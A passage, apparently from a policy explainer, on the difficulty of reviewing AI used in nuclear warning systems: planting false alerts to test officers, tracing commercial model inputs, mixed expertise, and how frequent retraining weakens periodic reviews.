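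| Engineers can test the technology adequately | There are no records of real nuclear attacks to test it on | How rare an error the tests could have detected |

Reviewers could plant a false attack in the software's output during an exercise and see whether anyone caught it. They would need many such trials. Even if officers caught every planted error in 20 exercises, their true miss rate could still be as high as about one in seven, at 95 percent confidence.

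Reviewers would also need to trace information from one organization to another. A check that began at the nuclear command centers might miss a commercial model that had summarized the intelligence before it reached them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI, so a review team would need both kinds of expertise. The Senate committee's bill could help by requiring the Pentagon to record failures and near misses in military AI.

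Retraining would make periodic reviews less useful. If engineers retrain a model every three months, a review every five years would examine only one of every 20 versions. Governments could require a smaller review before each major update, though this would slow adoption, which the new American memorandum is meant to speed up.

Each country can review its own systems without waiting for a treaty or showing its secrets to a rival. But because those secrets stay hidden, the review gives other governments little proof that that country's warnings are sound.
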